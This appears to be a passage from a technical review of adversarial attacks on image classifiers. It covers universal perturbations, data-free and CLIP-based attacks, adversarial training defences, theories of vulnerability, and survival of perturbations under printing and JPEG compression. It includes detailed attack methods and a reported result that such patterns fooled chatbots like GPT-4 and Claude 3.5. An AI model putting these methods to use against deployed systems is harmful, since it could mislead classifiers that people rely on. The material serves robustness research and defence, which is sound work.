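This is an FGSM step applied to a batch average. The formula is exactly FGSM when the batch contains a single image, v starts at zero, the loss is below the cap, and α equals ε. With small steps and many batches, it resembles BIM, except that each step uses a different group of images.

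The size of a gradient entry matters here, unlike in FGSM, because an image with large gradients can outweigh several others. If three images have gradients of +0.03, −0.01 and −0.01 at the same pixel, the average is positive and the attack brightens that pixel, although FGSM would darken it in two of the three images.

Using the gradient's sign also strengthens the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, patterns with a budget of 8 reduced accuracy to 13.79% when the attack used signs, but only to 42.56% when it used the plain averaged gradient. Adding momentum to the plain gradient worked as well as taking the sign.

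Shafahi's group compared their attack with the original algorithm on ImageNet at ε = 10, running each for ten passes through the same 5,000 training images.

| | GoogLeNet (Inception v1) | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy on clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the original algorithm's pattern | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under the gradient-ascent pattern | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the original algorithm | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
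| Time for gradient ascent | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |

Gradient ascent was about 20 times faster on GoogLeNet and 6 times faster on VGG-16. Much of the speedup comes from dropping DeepFool, which runs its own series of steps for each image.

### Training networks to resist universal perturbations

A fast attack makes it practical to attack the network throughout training. In universal adversarial training, the program keeps a single pattern v and adds it to every image. For each batch, it first updates the network's parameters to lower the loss, then updates v to raise it. Because v carries over from batch to batch, one update per batch is enough, whereas PGD training starts a new search for every image. Universal adversarial training takes about twice as long as normal training.

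Shafahi's group also tried a faster version, which updates the network and the pattern from the same backward pass and adds almost no training time. They tested each CIFAR-10 network by computing new universal patterns for it with a budget of 8.

| Training method | Accuracy under universal perturbations | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| FGSM examples | 51.0% | 91.42% |
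| Seven-step PGD examples | 86.1% | 87.25% |
| Universal, sign update | 91.8% | 93.50% |
| Universal, Adam update | 91.6% | 94.28% |
| Universal, low-cost version | 86.1% | 93.5% |

Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each value. PGD training protects against universal patterns because a per-image attacker could also choose any such pattern. The universal pattern lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Universal training does better because it loses less accuracy on clean images, and it takes about a quarter of the computation.

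The protection doesn't extend far beyond universal attacks. Under 20-step PGD, the network trained with the sign update scored 17.21% and the one trained with Adam scored 2.57%.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. A ResNet-101 trained the same way scored 74.43% under attack, compared with 7.23% after ordinary training. These gains are much larger than the gain from fine-tuning VGG-F, most likely because that fine-tuning used a fixed set of ten patterns, which a network can learn to ignore individually, while universal training keeps changing the pattern as the network adapts.

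### Generators and patterns computed without images

Some methods train a second neural network to produce universal patterns from random numbers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes two of them. One, NAG, uses a two-part loss. The first rewards patterns that lower the target network's confidence in its original label, and the second rewards patterns that differ from one another in their effect on the network's internal features. This gives the attacker many patterns instead of one.

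Other attackers may have a network but none of the images it was built for. Data-free methods replace the images with random noise z and try to overload the network's internal layers. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, give the objective of an influential method, GD-UAP, which amounts to

maximise the average over z of Σ log ‖Aᵢ(z + v)‖₂ with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

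Here Aᵢ is the output of the network's i-th layer. The objective uses no labels or class scores. A pattern that produces very strong responses in many layers tends to mask the responses to a real picture, so the network can't extract the features it needs.

Early data-free patterns were unreliable. In the figures Lee's group collected for ε = 10, GD-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 90.0% of images but ResNet-152 on 46.0%. Lee's group blamed the noise because it contains nothing resembling an object.

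Their solution relies on the tendency of universal patterns to look like objects to a network. One pattern computed on DenseNet-121 was classified as a safe when the network saw all of it, but smaller regions of it came out as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. So their method, PSP-UAP, uses the unfinished pattern as a source of training images:

1. Add random noise to the current pattern.
2. Cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size.
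3. Rotate, rescale or shuffle the parts of each one at random.
4. Give more weight to the regions on which the pattern has changed the network's output least.
5. Update the pattern to strengthen the network's responses to these regions with the pattern added.

This raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 to 85.65%, compared with 73.15% for the best earlier data-free method. Random transformations had hurt results when the training images were pure noise, but they helped once the images had some content.

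PSP-UAP still relies on some images, because Lee and colleagues chose its settings using 1,000 ImageNet training images. An attacker could probably reuse those settings, and using the same value of one setting for all networks barely changed the results. The type of network limits the attack more seriously. On DeiT3, a vision transformer, the pattern had a fooling rate of only 9.54%, even though it was computed on that same network. The rate was 86.57% on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network of similar age.

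### Dynamic maximin optimisation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, return to attacks that use real images and make the practice harder. Before each update of the pattern, their method adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss on the current batch. It then adjusts the images themselves in the same direction. Only after this does it change the pattern to raise the loss:

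maximise the average of J(θ*, xᵢ* + v, yᵢ) over v

where θ* and xᵢ* are the adjusted parameters and images. Both must stay close to the originals, and the permitted distance grows during training so that the pattern meets easy cases first. A pattern that succeeds against many slightly different networks should depend less on the details of any one of them.

The benefit is greatest when the attacker has few images. The table lists fooling rates at ε = 10 on the network used to compute the pattern. AT-UAP (2022) adjusts only the images, and SGA (2023) combines gradients from several small batches.

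| Method | GoogLeNet, 10,000 images | GoogLeNet, 500 images | ResNet-152, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 55.0% | 15.9% | 57.4% | 18.0% |
| Gradient ascent (Shafahi's group) | 86.1% | 55.4% | 90.3% | 18.9% |
| SGA | 88.5% | 68.1% | 92.9% | 43.0% |
| AT-UAP | 92.6% | 80.6% | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| Dynamic maximin | 93.3% | 88.1% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

The original algorithm did considerably worse here than in the 2016 paper, which reported fooling rates of 78.9% for GoogLeNet with 10,000 images and over 30% with 500. Results evidently depend on the implementation, so part of the apparent progress since 2016 may come from weak reruns of the original algorithm. With 10,000 images, the best recent methods differ by less than a percentage point on ResNet-152.

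Universal perturbations can transfer well between networks even when they are computed without real images. Lee's and Zhang's groups both computed patterns on AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 with a budget of 10, and tested each on the other four networks. Zhang's group used 10,000 images, but PSP-UAP, the data-free method from Lee's group, had a higher average fooling rate for every source network, by 1 to 10 percentage points. With ResNet-152 as the source, PSP-UAP averaged 77.7% and Zhang's method 68.5%. The two groups ran separate tests, so small differences mean little, but PSP-UAP clearly does no worse. Its random transformations may explain this, since random resizing also improved the transfer of BIM.

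Patterns computed on vision transformers can also fool convolutional networks. One that Zhang's group computed on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fooled five convolutional networks on an average of 54.6% of images, compared with 40.5% for gradient ascent.

### Stochastic universal perturbations

*Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theoretical problem with clipping. Suppose the budget is 10 and a pixel is black (0) in one image and white (255) in another. The first image allows changes from 0 to +10 and the second allows changes from −10 to 0, so the only change both allow is zero. Jin and colleagues prove that if an attack keeps clipping its pattern to fit each image in turn, and the pattern converges, it must converge to values that all the images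 allow. With enough images, the pattern may be reduced to almost nothing.

They propose clipping to the average of the images' limits instead, which in this example allows changes from −5 to +5. Their method, SUAP, also adds random noise to the pattern at each step. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the pattern's average loss on the images used to compute it and on new images. The bound falls exponentially at first, then rises slowly to at most a fixed value.

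The problem affects only programs that clip the stored pattern itself to each image's range, as well as limiting its norm. The algorithms published by Moosavi-Dezfooli's, Shafahi's and Zhang's groups limit only the norm. A small gap does not show that an attack is strong, because a pattern of all zeros also has no gap.

### One public model as the only source

All the attacks so far need the target network or one trained for the same task. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP instead, a publicly available model that measures how well an image matches a caption. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when an image and a caption match. The attacker needs no access to the target network or its training data, only the names of the network's classes and a public set of other images.

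The attack, UnivIntruder, is targeted. For each public image, it computes how the pattern shifts the image's embedding. It also computes the shift from the caption for the image's real class to the caption for the target class, such as "hen". It then adjusts the pattern so that the image shift points in the same direction as this caption shift, and away from the caption shifts towards other classes. Using shifts instead of embeddings cancels out features that all the public images share, such as a bluish tint. Random rotations, rescaling and blank patches keep the pattern from relying on fine details of CLIP.

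With a budget of 32, ImageNet networks gave the chosen target label to 67% of the attacked images on average. This is a much stricter measure than the fooling rate. Three earlier targeted attacks achieved at most 28% with CLIP as their source. Xu's group submitted 100 images with a budget of 16 to online services and report success rates of up to 84% on image search engines and up to 80% on chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

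Ten volunteers with experience in the field could mostly see the pattern in attacked images at a budget of 32. At 16, they judged it invisible in 64.5% of images, but the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.3% to 71.1%.

### Self-supervised networks

Many newer image networks are trained on unlabelled pictures, for instance to produce similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested seven such self-supervised networks and one trained with labels, all with the same ResNet-50 design. Universal perturbations reduced the labelled network's ImageNet accuracy by 50% relative to its accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust self-supervised network, MoCoV3, lost 38%, but another, SwAV, also lost 50%.

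Learning without labels does not by itself protect a network from universal perturbations. MoCoV1, an early version of the most robust network, lost 77% of its accuracy, while MoCoV2 lost 39%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to extra layers that MoCoV2 uses during training. Longer training also made SwAV and MoCoV3 more resistant.

### Strengths

Once the attacker has the pattern, they only have to add it to an image, which takes one addition per pixel value. This step doesn't require a gradient, a copy of the network or a computer powerful enough to run the network. It also works on new images, such as frames from a live camera.

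Computing a universal perturbation also takes fewer gradients than running BIM on each image when the attack covers many images. Ten passes through 5,000 images, as in the comparison by Shafahi's group, require 50,000 image gradients. BIM with 20 steps uses that many on 2,500 images and needs 20 more for each additional image.

### Weaknesses

A universal perturbation has to work on very different pictures, so it needs a larger budget than one made for a single image. Shafahi and colleagues note that universal attacks on ImageNet typically use a budget of 10, while a single-image perturbation can often do considerable damage with a budget of 2. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised the average fooling rate of PSP-UAP patterns computed on ResNet-50 from 50.1% to 87.5% across four networks, including ResNet-50 itself. Lee's group adds that a universal pattern can become visible on large plain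 areas, where a perturbation designed for that image would look cleaner.

Computing the strongest universal perturbation can be slow. On VGG-16, the dynamic maximin method took 2 hours and 21 minutes, five times as long as gradient ascent. An attacker who wants to fool only a few images would do better with BIM.

A defender can also learn to recognise a fixed pattern. Besides training the classifier on universal patterns, the defender can place a second network in front of it to detect and remove them. A 2018 defence called the perturbation rectifying network works this way. Shafahi's group warn that attackers who knew about similar filters have easily got past them with perturbations made for individual images.

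## Why one pattern can fool a classifier on most images

A universal perturbation is far smaller than random noise with the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet photograph, ten times the norm of their universal patterns. If the boundaries between classes ran in unrelated directions near different photographs, the best universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise. The directions of the boundaries must therefore be related across photographs.

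*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that explanations of single-image attacks, such as near-linearity, do not easily extend to universal attacks. It describes two alternatives. The decision boundaries near different images may have a similar shape, or the pattern may contain a feature that the network responds to more strongly than it does to the picture.

### Boundaries that face the same way

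DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation, r, that takes an image to the boundary of its class. Because r is perpendicular to the boundary, its direction shows the boundary's orientation near that image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group computed r for many validation images on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. They scaled each r to length 1, made it a column of a matrix and computed the matrix's singular values. The first singular value measures how strongly the columns line up with the single direction that fits them best. Each later value measures how strongly they line up with the best-fitting direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Three arrows of length 1 spread evenly around a circle give two singular values of 1.22, while the nearly parallel arrows (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) give 1.69 and 0.40.

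In a linear classifier with two classes, every r lies along the same line, so only one singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, unlike those of random directions, so combinations of relatively few directions make up most of the r perturbations. All the combinations of these directions form a low-dimensional subspace.

A perturbation inside this subspace should push many images towards their boundaries. To test this, the group drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 directions and added it to images they had not used to find those directions.

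| Perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random direction among all pixel values | 10% |
| Random direction in the 100-dimensional subspace | nearly 38% |
| Pattern computed by the universal algorithm | 85% |

The shared directions clearly matter, but they explain less than half of the computed pattern's success. The group attributed the rest to the algorithm picking an especially good direction instead of a random one, but that doesn't explain why one direction suits so many images.

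The estimate of 20,000 for random noise is an image's distance to the boundary multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values, so the typical distance is about 50. A random vector of norm 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given direction in that subspace. This is enough to cross a boundary 50 away, but the vector points away from the boundary for half of the images. By this rough calculation, if the boundaries were flat and every r lay entirely in the subspace, the vector would fool about 40% of images, close to the measured 38%. To fool 85%, a pattern must either point toward the boundary for nearly all images or cross boundaries that lie in both directions.

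### Boundaries that curve around the image

Curved boundaries allow the second possibility. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) began by proving a result for flat boundaries. If the perturbations r lie almost entirely in an m-dimensional subspace, a step either forwards or backwards along some direction fools the classifier on most images. The required norm grows with √m, and in deep networks m is usually larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000 and a target of 80% of images, the theorem guarantees success only for a perturbation about 260 times as long as the distance to the boundary. CaffeNet's universal pattern is about 40 times that distance. The group concluded that flat boundaries explain only part of the vulnerability.

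Positive curvature means the boundary bends towards the image, like the wall of a round room. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the boundary, and the boundary in some cross-section is a circle of radius 50. Moving the image sideways, at right angles to r, takes it across the boundary after √(50² − 49²) ≈ 10 units in either direction. If the boundary were flat, sideways movement would never reach it.

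The theorem for curved boundaries sets every image's distance to the boundary at 1 and has two main conditions:

- Near almost every image, a quadratic surface must enclose the region in which the label stays the same.
- One m-dimensional subspace must work for almost all images. Along most directions in it, the boundary must have a positive curvature of at least κ.

If both hold, some universal perturbation has a norm of at most

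√(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

and fools at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. Here β is the largest share of directions in the subspace that may fail the curvature condition, and δ is a further share of failures that the attacker accepts. Stronger curvature allows a smaller perturbation. The theorem doesn't require the r perturbations to line up, and its proof implies that random vectors from the curved subspace should work.

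The group tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10. They used 100 training images to find the directions with the largest average positive curvature, and confirmed that the boundary also curved positively along them near new images. Random combinations of these directions fooled nearly 85% of validation images. The original universal algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of r perturbations did worse.

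This is better evidence than the CaffeNet test, because random vectors matched a pattern that an algorithm had searched for. But LeNet is a much smaller network with ten classes, so its 85% is not comparable with CaffeNet's result. For CaffeNet, the group showed only cross-sections of the boundary. These were strongly curved along the universal pattern and nearly flat in random directions, even though the algorithm that produced the pattern makes no use of curvature.

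A shared curved subspace would also explain why one network has many universal patterns, and why retraining on ten of them gives little protection against the rest. The subspaces of LeNet and a second network partly overlapped, which may help explain why patterns transfer between networks. But curvature alone does not make a network easy to attack. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, and that curved boundaries are not always closer than flat ones.

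### A pattern that outweighs the picture

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, explained universal perturbations without relying on decision boundaries. They separately gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded all 1,000 class scores before softmax for each. They computed the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum and those for each part. This correlation is 1 when plotting one set of scores against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. The part with the higher correlation has more influence on the output.

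To check the measure, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and added together the two photographs in each pair. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs. The correlation correctly identified which photograph it was in 96% of these cases.

They then added different perturbations to a randomly chosen photograph:

- With random noise of standard deviation about 26, the image's scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the sum.
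- With a universal pattern aimed at the label "sea lion", the image's correlation was close to 0 and the pattern's was much higher.
- An untargeted universal pattern also had more influence than the image, but by a smaller margin.
- A PGD perturbation made for that one image had little influence by this measure, even though it changed the label.

The group summed this up as "UAPs are features while images behave like noise to them". If that is right, an attacker should be able to compute a targeted pattern from almost any photographs. To test this, the group computed patterns from three collections other than ImageNet, with a budget of 10 and eight target labels. On average, these patterns made GoogLeNet give the target label to 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 59.9% for patterns computed from ImageNet itself. Patterns computed from plain white images or random noise worked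 less well, so the realistic content of photographs still matters.

The feature is also mostly specific to one network. A "sea lion" pattern computed on ResNet-152 made that network label 70% of images "sea lion". On four other networks, it changed the labels of 42% to 55% of images, but fewer than 2% became "sea lion". The pattern therefore fools other networks mostly through something other than the target class's feature.

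Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested how much these features reveal about real objects. They repeated an experiment by Ilyas's group, training a network on perturbed images labelled with the perturbation's target. The network scored 74.5% on normal photographs when trained with perturbations made for single images, but only 23.2% when trained with universal patterns. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Yet universal patterns look more like their targets to people, and the regions that most resembled the target, such as a bird's head, were also the most effective. A pattern can therefore strongly activate a class in one network while containing little of what distinguishes that class in real photographs.

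### What the dominant labels suggest

Universal patterns tend to make a classifier assign images to a few dominant labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the attack. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in each group pointed to the same label. The researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, but this remains a hypothesis.

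Neither geometric argument predicts that certain labels will dominate. Each r leads to the nearest other class, which varies from image to image, and the curvature theorem guarantees only that the label changes. The feature account explains the dominant labels better, because adding the same strong feature to every image should often produce the same label. Strictly applied, it predicts a single label for all images, but GoogLeNet had several. This is consistent with untargeted patterns having a weaker influence, so that the image still affects the label. Targeted patterns can't be used to test the prediction, because the attacker chooses the label.

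Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected curvature with features. For each class, they found the directions in which the boundary around that class had the most positive average curvature. When they moved images far enough along such a direction, forwards or backwards, the classifier assigned most of them to that class. On CIFAR-10, adding faint diamond stripes to an image of a deer made the classifier label it a "frog". Moving images along directions of strongly negative curvature took them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions had almost no effect.

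The networks also relied on these directions for ordinary images. When Jetley's group kept only a fairly small number of highly curved directions in the images, the networks often retained much of their accuracy. A positively curved direction can therefore also be a class feature, and the two accounts may partly describe the same thing. But this method selects the class before finding the direction, so it does not show why an untargeted algorithm favours particular labels. The algorithm may favour the classes whose features it can activate with the smallest change.

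### Patterns built from singular vectors

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal patterns without using class scores or boundaries. Their method disturbs a hidden layer inside the network. The layer's Jacobian J(x) is a matrix that gives the rate at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel value. For a small pattern v, the layer's output changes by about J(x)v, so the attacker looks for the pattern that causes the largest total change over a batch of images:

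maximise Σ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q with ‖v‖∞ = ε

The number q determines how much the largest changes count. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the matrix J made by stacking the Jacobians of all the images. For 64 images, this matrix could take up about 30 terabytes, so the program computes products with it without ever storing it. It repeats the update

v ← ε · sign(Jᵀψ(Jv)), where ψ(z) = sign(z)|z|^(q−1)

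The product Jv gives the change in each output caused by the current pattern, ψ gives more weight to the largest changes, and multiplying by Jᵀ maps the weighted changes back to the pixels. With a single image and the loss in place of the layer, this method becomes FGSM.

With 64 images and a budget of 10, the best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. The pattern made for VGG-19 fooled ResNet-50 on 47% of images, slightly more than ResNet-50's own pattern did. Patterns made from early layers generally worked best, and they looked like edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that false edges disrupt a basic stage of image processing that many networks share. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adapts the method to change only a limited number of pixels.

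A larger disturbance in a layer did not always change more labels. On VGG-19, a later layer had a singular value of 3,064, about four times that of the best early layer, but its pattern fooled the classifier on only 52% of images.

This method uses only first derivatives, so an attacker can fool a classifier on more than half of the images without measuring curvature. Its patterns do not always act like a strong rival feature. The new labels usually had fairly low probabilities, and in one image that Khrulkov and Oseledets followed, a larger pattern made the two highest probabilities almost equal. Some universal patterns may therefore work mainly by disrupting the picture's own features.

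### Recent evidence

Recent studies support parts of both accounts but do not show which is correct. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) measured the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few units dominate and high when many contribute. Targeted universal patterns barely changed the entropy in early layers. In deep layers, attacked images had much lower entropy than clean ones, close to that of the pattern alone. This agrees with the idea that the pattern's features dominate the image's.

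Sun's group then changed images to lower their entropy and trained networks to label them correctly, without computing any universal patterns. The average success rate of targeted universal attacks on seven networks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. This result is stronger evidence for the feature account than a correlation would be, but it doesn't rule out the geometric account, because retraining also changes the boundaries.

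New measurements complicate the curvature account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used a new method to correct errors in earlier curvature estimates. Near CIFAR-10 images, the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tended to have negative average curvature, so they bent away from the image more than towards it. But every boundary point they measured also curved positively in some directions, and the 2017 theorem requires only a small set of such directions shared by many images. Paiton's group chose directions separately for each image, so their results do not show whether such a set exists. They also found that adversarial training made boundaries flatter and farther from the images. Either change could explain why PGD-trained networks resist universal patterns.

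The two accounts could have a common cause in training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied two-layer networks that sort data from k separate clusters into two classes. They proved that under certain conditions, gradient descent, the standard training method, makes each unit respond to an average of many clusters' features instead of one cluster's. An attacker can then fool the network by moving inputs against this average. The perturbation needed is about √k times smaller than for the most robust network possible, or about a tenth of the size with 100 clusters. Such an average is both a feature and a direction that many inputs share. Li's group also found averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the proof does not cover deep networks or explain the curvature of their decision boundaries.

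## Which perturbations survive photographs, compression and other image changes

In the experiments so far, the classifier received each perturbed image exactly as the attacker computed it. In practice, a website may compress the image, a phone may resize it, or a camera may photograph a printed copy. These changes also alter the perturbation, so an image that fooled the classifier before may no longer do so.

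### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss with the destruction rate: among images that an attack had fooled, the share that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation T. Let C(x, y) equal 1 if the classifier gives image x its true label y, and 0 if it does not. Then

d = Σ C(x, y) · [1 − C(x_adv, y)] · C(T(x_adv), y) / Σ C(x, y) · [1 − C(x_adv, y)]

Both sums run over all the test images. The bottom sum counts the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and the top sum counts how many of those the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation.

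Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack fools it on 60 of those 80. If compression restores the correct label for 24 of the 60, the destruction rate is 24/60 = 40%. The rate excludes the 20 images that the classifier mislabeled before the attack and the 20 on which the attack failed.

A transformation can cause errors itself, so the destruction rate can be low even if the perturbation is gone. If compression removed the perturbation completely but also made the classifier mislabel a quarter of clean images, only about 45 of the 60 images would recover, a destruction rate of 75%. Turning every image black would give a rate near zero. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the classifier's accuracy on transformed clean images.

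The rate also doesn't reflect how many images the attack fooled before the image change. An attack that fools 40 images and loses 10% of them ends with 36 wrong labels, while one that fools 78 and loses 40% ends with about 47.

### Printing and photographing

Kurakin's group attacked Inception v3 with FGSM, BIM and the iterative least-likely-class method, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each attack and budget, they ran two experiments with 102 images each. In the average case, they picked the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they picked images that the network labelled correctly when clean, but whose true class was not among its five most probable after the attack. The network also had to give its chosen label a probability of at least 80%. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who can choose which image to show.

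The researchers printed clean and perturbed images side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet. They then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. A program used the QR codes to straighten each photo and cut out the images. It discarded any photo in which it could not find all four codes, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%.

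The table gives the top-1 destruction rates.

| Attack and choice of images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, average case | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, prefiltered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| BIM, average case | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| BIM, prefiltered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class, average case | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
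| Least-likely class, prefiltered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

FGSM had the lowest destruction rate at every budget in both cases, and the least-likely-class method had the highest. But the budget mattered about as much as the choice between FGSM and BIM. In the average case, photographing destroyed a slightly larger share of FGSM perturbations at a budget of 4 than of BIM perturbations at a budget of 16.

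The samples were small. In the average case at ε = 16, the network correctly labelled 87 of the 102 clean images and 37 of their FGSM versions, so the 12.5% rate comes from only about 50 images. BIM's 40.4% rate comes from a similar number. Each rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points, though the gap between them is 28 points.

Photographing the images also caused errors without any attack, and the error rate differed between experiments because each used different images. In the prefiltered case at ε = 16, the network labelled 81.8% of the clean photos correctly in the FGSM experiment, 93.3% in the BIM experiment and 95.8% in the least-likely-class experiment. Dividing each destruction rate by the matching clean accuracy roughly corrects for this. The rates rise to 6%, 64% and 91%, and their order stays the same.

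Prefiltering for images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence helped FGSM but hurt the other two attacks. At ε = 16, it lowered FGSM's destruction rate from 12.5% to 5.1% and raised BIM's from 40.4% to 60.0%. Kurakin's group had not expected this. An attacker who uses BIM therefore cannot assume that the images with the most confident wrong labels are the most likely to survive being printed and photographed.

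For an attacker, the final error rate matters more than the destruction rate. By that measure, printing and photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks, and FGSM went from weakest to strongest. In the average case at ε = 16, the network's accuracy on the digital images was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under BIM and 1.0% under the least-likely-class method. On the photos, it was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%, respectively.

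FGSM's advantage was smaller when an image counted as recovered if the true class returned to the top five. By that measure, photographing destroyed 40.0% of FGSM's successes, 69.4% of BIM's and 85.1% of the least-likely-class method's. An attacker using FGSM could expect about two thirds of printed images to get a wrong top label, but the true class to fall out of the top five in only about a third.

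The group also tested a few prints on a phone app that ran a different network. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the perturbed versions. This showed that a printed black-box attack can work, but the group did not measure how often.

### Brightness, contrast, blur and noise

Photographing an image changes it in many ways at once. To separate these changes, Kurakin's group attacked a fixed set of 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16, then applied one artificial change at a time.

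Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM perturbations and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% to 90% for the iterative methods. None of these changes destroyed every perturbation. FGSM was again the most robust of the three attacks and the least-likely-class method the least robust, so the ranking from the photographs does not depend on one printer or one phone.

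Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, found the same resistance to brightness changes in FGSM. They shifted the brightness of attacked images at random by up to 32 steps. With FGSM at a budget of 10, the accuracy of Inception v3 rose only from 33.0% to 33.2%. The same shifts raised accuracy from 0% to 79.4% under DeepFool, whose minimal perturbations move images barely past the decision boundary.

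### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people notice them least. A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls how much detail the rounding removes.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with FGSM and then applied JPG compression at quality 75 to the images (*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*). OverFeat's accuracy on clean images was 58%.

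| FGSM budget | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

So a small increase in the budget was enough to make FGSM resist ordinary compression. Dziugaite and her co-authors also tested whether any change of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They took the changes JPEG made to each image, shuffled them to random positions, and added them to the attacked image. At a budget of 1, this lowered accuracy to 7%, whereas JPEG raised it to 48%. JPEG therefore helps because of where and how it changes the image, not simply because it adds noise.

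Stronger compression does not always help. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues varied the JPEG quality of images from CIFAR-10 and of German traffic signs. At first, stronger compression made FGSM and DeepFool succeed less often. Beyond a certain point, the network mislabeled more images again, probably because it had trouble with the damage from compression itself. Retraining the network on compressed images reduced that problem.

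Neither of these studies included BIM, but Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018) tested it alongside FGSM in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, using 1,000 ImageNet images and Inception v3. They set compression strength by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the compressed image is closer to the original. Compression changes pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 7 at 31 decibels and about 14 at 25 decibels.

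| Treatment | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | BIM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| JPEG, 31 decibels | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| JPEG, 28 decibels | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| JPEG, 25 decibels | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| JPEG, 23 decibels | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |
| JPEG2000, smallest file | 63.4% | 52.3% | 42.8% | 51.1% |

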